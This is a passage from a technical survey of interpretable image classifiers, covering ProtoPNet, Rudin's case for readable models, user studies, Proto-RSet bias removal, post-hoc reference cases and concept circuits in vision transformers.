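3. For each learned prototype, it converts the distance to the closest cell into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a class score for each species.
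5. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

The similarity score is

$$s_j = \max_z \; \ln \frac{\|z-p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity to the stored head of that species was 3.95, while the similarity to the stored head of a Brewer's sparrow was 1.45.

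During training, the learned prototypes can drift to points that match no real picture. The program therefore replaces each with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, and then readjusts the final weights. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement does not change a correct prediction if several conditions hold. One is that the best class must lead the next by at least

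$$2m \ln\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of learned prototypes per class and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With ten per class, the lead has to be at least 13.9, or odds of about a million to one. The theorem therefore covers only extremely confident predictions.

### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The argument rests on five premises, and it applies to diagnosis because it also covers troubleshooting.

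**Readable models need not be less accurate.** In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin also offers a general reason. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, called the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. Rudin presents this as a theory still to be confirmed.

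The evidence is mixed. On the London trips, the network predicted better than the choice model, although another readable model might have closed the gap. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the readable network got one more digit wrong in 10,000 than an ordinary network, and one more car in 154. On cropped photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary networks on which they built it:

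| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet made the two weakest networks more accurate and the other four less accurate. The best single ProtoPNet was about two percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Combining three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, but this leaves a reader about 6,000 learned prototypes to examine, and Chen and colleagues do not report the accuracy of three ordinary networks combined.

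Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She also argues that users cannot trust the explanations if a tenth of them are wrong.

This conclusion is too strong for diagnosis. A method that is wrong one time in ten is still useful if a mistake leads only to an unnecessary test. Rudin seems to accept something similar when discussing a network that read the word "portable" on chest X-rays. The word identified the type of X-ray machine, and Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

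A prototype is an input that the network scores highly, not an imitation of the network, but an analyst can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Rudin describes a similar mistake about COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the score may depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. In the same way, someone who sees a light-skinned face in a prototype of "academic gown" might conclude that the network relies on skin colour, even if it responds to faces of any colour.

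**Explanations leave out too much.** Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Prototypes of a husky and a flute would presumably look different, but they still would not show how the network combines features. ProtoPNet, a network built to be readable, leaves a similar gap because it does not indicate whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture.

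**People cannot combine a black box with outside information.** COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who wants to account for it cannot tell how much to add to the score. A published list of inputs would be enough to show the judge that this factor is missing. Even a readable model that adds up points would not show how many to add for the missing factor, and its points for past crimes might already cover part of it. But the judge could at least see those points, whereas a prototype does not show how much each factor adds to the score.

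**Complicated models lead to more human error.** COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of them, the probability of at least one error in a questionnaire is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. This is a good argument for using fewer inputs, but a readable sum with 130 terms would have the same problem. Rudin also says that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so its faults are evidence against secrecy more than against neural networks.

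Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, but argues that the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Alwosheel and colleagues did this when they published the fit of a choice model alongside that of their network.

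### Whether people can read them

The final sum in ProtoPNet is easy to follow, because anyone with the similarity scores and weights could compute the weighted sum and get the network's answer. It is harder to see why the network gives two patches a high similarity score.

In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to make this clearer with ProtoConcepts. Each prototype it learns is a region rather than a point, and the reader sees several training patches from that region. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the network is probably comparing colour.

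The test used ten photographs of birds. For each photograph, participants saw visual explanations for the network's two most likely species, without the probabilities, and had to choose the one it had predicted. People who saw explanations from ProtoConcepts, which shows more patches than ProtoPNet, were right 62.1% of the time. Those who saw explanations from ProtoPNet were right 51.5% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each method had 49 usable responses.

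A hummingbird example shows how one patch can mislead. ProtoPNet matched a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a patch with a red throat, the feature a birdwatcher would use to recognise it. The patches from ProtoConcepts suggested that it was comparing the grey head and the transition to the body, whether the throat was red or grey. The two networks may have learned different things, but a reader could easily have accepted the red throat as the whole explanation from the single patch.

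*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which post-hoc explanations did no worse than those from a model built to be readable. Participants tried to predict a model's output from its explanation. When the model was right, they succeeded 43% of the time with ProtoTree, which arranges learned prototypes in a decision tree, and 48% of the time with GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map. When the model was wrong, they succeeded 33% of the time with ProtoTree and 36% with GradCAM.

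These networks are difficult to interpret partly because they do not judge similarity as people do. Nauta and Seifert report that compressing a photograph, or adding noise too faint to see, can drastically reduce ProtoPNet's similarity scores. They add that the reasoning is faithful by design, but the pictures of the learned prototypes may not be, because ProtoPNet can mark the wrong area when it matches pixels to a stored list of numbers.

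Everyday objects are easier to identify from prototypes. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people the learned prototypes for ten ordinary classes, such as snowmobiles. The participants guessed the class correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. But they judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. People can recognise a snowmobile from a few good prototypes and ignore the rest, but the network may use them all.

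The researchers also trained ProtoPNet on artificial scenes of simple shapes, where they knew which shapes defined each class. Test accuracy was high, but all the learned prototypes for one class showed the background, which revealed a fault in the network. These stored background patches are part of the network's own calculation, provided that ProtoPNet has marked the right area, whereas an odd background in a synthesised prototype might come from the prior or the step size.

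*This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), finds similar problems across the field, including redundant patches, irrelevant patches in medical images and patches that contain several features. A small set of learned prototypes is easier to read, but a larger one lets the network learn more meaningful features, and nobody knows how to find the best number. The survey also lists better predictive performance as a research goal, so the accuracy problem remains.

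### Removing a bias by hand

A reader who finds a bad patch in ProtoPNet would like to delete it. Setting its weight to zero can harm the network, because the other weights were chosen with that patch in place. Suppose two patches show the same wing, and the training error is lowest when their weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, add up to 2:

$$\text{error} = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

If both weights are 1, the error is 0. Deleting one patch raises the error to 1, unless the other weight rises to 2.

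*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, a method that makes such adjustments automatically. It keeps the image network and the learned prototypes fixed and estimates which sets of final weights would keep the training error below a chosen limit. These sets form an ellipsoid around the best weights. When a user deletes a prototype, the program looks for a point inside the ellipsoid where that prototype has a weight of zero. If there is none, it warns the user that the deletion would push the error above the limit.

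To test the method, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs and unaltered photographs of 100 other species, and confirmed that some of its learned prototypes showed the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every learned prototype that focused entirely on a square.

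On average, participants removed 80.8 learned prototypes in 33.6 minutes, only 2.1 of which were computation. Validation accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Setting the same weights to zero without adjusting the others lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Retraining the final layer took 8.4 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but did not guarantee that the deleted patches stayed out of the calculation.

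This is direct evidence that people without machine-learning expertise can change what a readable network uses, but weaker evidence that they can find a bias, because the researchers had told them what to look for. The number of patches they removed also varied widely (standard deviation 44.6), so some participants probably left many behind. A stricter test would be to move the coloured squares to the wrong species and check whether the repaired network still relied on them.

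Donnelly and colleagues also tried the method themselves on a network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven categories. They removed 9 of its 21 learned prototypes, which either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they removed a tenth prototype despite a warning from Proto-RSet, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They count this as a success because the program prevented a harmful change. But the tenth patch also seemed to show something irrelevant, so the warning may have been a sign of how heavily the network relied on a shortcut. Proto-RSet guarantees performance only on the training data, so if a shortcut works throughout those data, the method will tend to keep it.

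### Reference cases for a network already trained

Designers have to choose ProtoPNet before training. Other methods add reference cases to a trained network, which makes them a compromise between post-hoc diagnosis and a model built to be readable.

ProtoFac (2020) approximates the activity of one layer as a weighted combination of a few real examples, such as image patches, and replaces the layer with this approximation. The result is a substitute for the original network, so Rudin's objection about faithfulness applies, and an analyst should check how often the two networks' predictions differ.

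KMEx (2024) keeps the encoder unchanged and replaces the final classifier. It clusters the encoded training examples of each class and uses the cluster centres as reference cases. A new input gets the class of the nearest centre. The explanation is faithful to the converted model, but that model may classify some inputs differently from the original, and its encoder is still as hard to read as before.

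The prototypical concept-based explanations of Dreyer and colleagues (2024) leave the network unchanged. The method estimates how much each internal concept contributed to each prediction, then groups the predictions for a class by these contributions. A real example near the centre of each group represents one typical way of reaching that class. Suppose a network recognises some horses by their legs and others by a copyright mark. The two kinds would fall into separate groups, and an analyst might notice the mark in the second. The method can also flag a new prediction that resembles none of the groups, which a synthesised prototype cannot do because it represents a class and not the spread of real cases within it.

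All three methods depend on real data, so unlike a search for a synthesised prototype, they cannot reveal a trigger missing from the analyst's examples.

### Tracing concepts through a network

Other researchers try to interpret the internal calculations of ordinary networks directly. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do this for vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's calculation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person works out what each feature represents from the images that activate it most. The connections between features form a concept circuit, for example from "wheels" and "windows" to "school bus".

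To check that the circuits matter, the researchers replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average values. Across 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not reduce it. The accuracy of DINO, a network trained without labels, fell only from 76% to 62%, so the circuits captured less of what its accuracy depends on.

Chen, Li and Peng then looked for concepts that are strongly connected to a class but rarely appear in pictures of it. They found that one transformer associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Earlier research had also found both associations. The search itself needs no human labels, but they show results for only two classes.

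The definition could also miss important faults. The method labels a concept "causal" if it has a strong connection to the class and often appears with it. In a collection where almost every dumbbell has an arm attached, the method could therefore wrongly label the arm causal. The researchers reduce this risk by combining pictures from three collections, but this helps only if one of them has dumbbells without arms. A synthesised prototype would show the arm however common it was, although a person would still have to decide that it was a fault.

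Concept circuits have an advantage in making repairs. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier tends to rely on the background. Chen, Li and Peng compared the circuits for pictures with each background and switched off the concepts that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The repair required no retraining, but they had to know that the background was the problem in order to choose the pictures.

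They acknowledge that the method captures the transformer's attention layers only indirectly, that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that the general circuits do not fully capture cause and effect.

### Guarantees, costs, repairs and prior knowledge

| Approach | What is guaranteed | Main cost | How to repair a fault | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised prototypes | The score of that one input | A search for each class, then tests on real inputs | Retrain on better data | What a sensible input looks like |
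| Linear choice model | The effect of each attribute on the utilities | Accuracy, if the true relations are complicated | Change the formula and refit it | Which signs and trade-offs are plausible |
| Learned prototypes | The sum that produces each class score | Special training and often some accuracy | Delete a patch and adjust the weights | The subject, and what the network treats as similar |
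| Reference cases added later | The final step, if they replace it | Examples to group, and checks against the original | Usually retrain | The subject, and how the method groups examples |
| Concept circuits | Nothing exact | Training and interpreting a second network | Switch off concepts | What the concepts mean and which are irrelevant |

For a table with a dozen attributes, fitting a choice model takes little enough effort to do every time. If the network predicts no better than the choice model, there is little reason to use the network, so it doesn't need diagnosing. If the network predicts better, the choice model can still provide expectations to test it against, as long as someone has checked the choice model's coefficients first.

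There is no such easy alternative for images. ProtoPNet's guarantee covers only the final step, which adds up similarity scores, but most of the network's computation goes into computing those similarities. People have had trouble following that part, even when shown the patches. A hospital that buys a finished network cannot switch it to a readable design, so it has to rely on post-hoc methods or ask the supplier for a different product.

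The approaches also require different knowledge. Almost anyone can judge a prototype of a banana, but it takes a birdwatcher to tell whether a stored patch of plumage is a sensible way to identify a sparrow. In the Proto-RSet experiment, untrained people could do the repair because a bright square on a bird is obviously wrong. Judging a medical image might require a radiologist, and even a radiologist may not recognise a marker that one hospital's machines leave on every scan.
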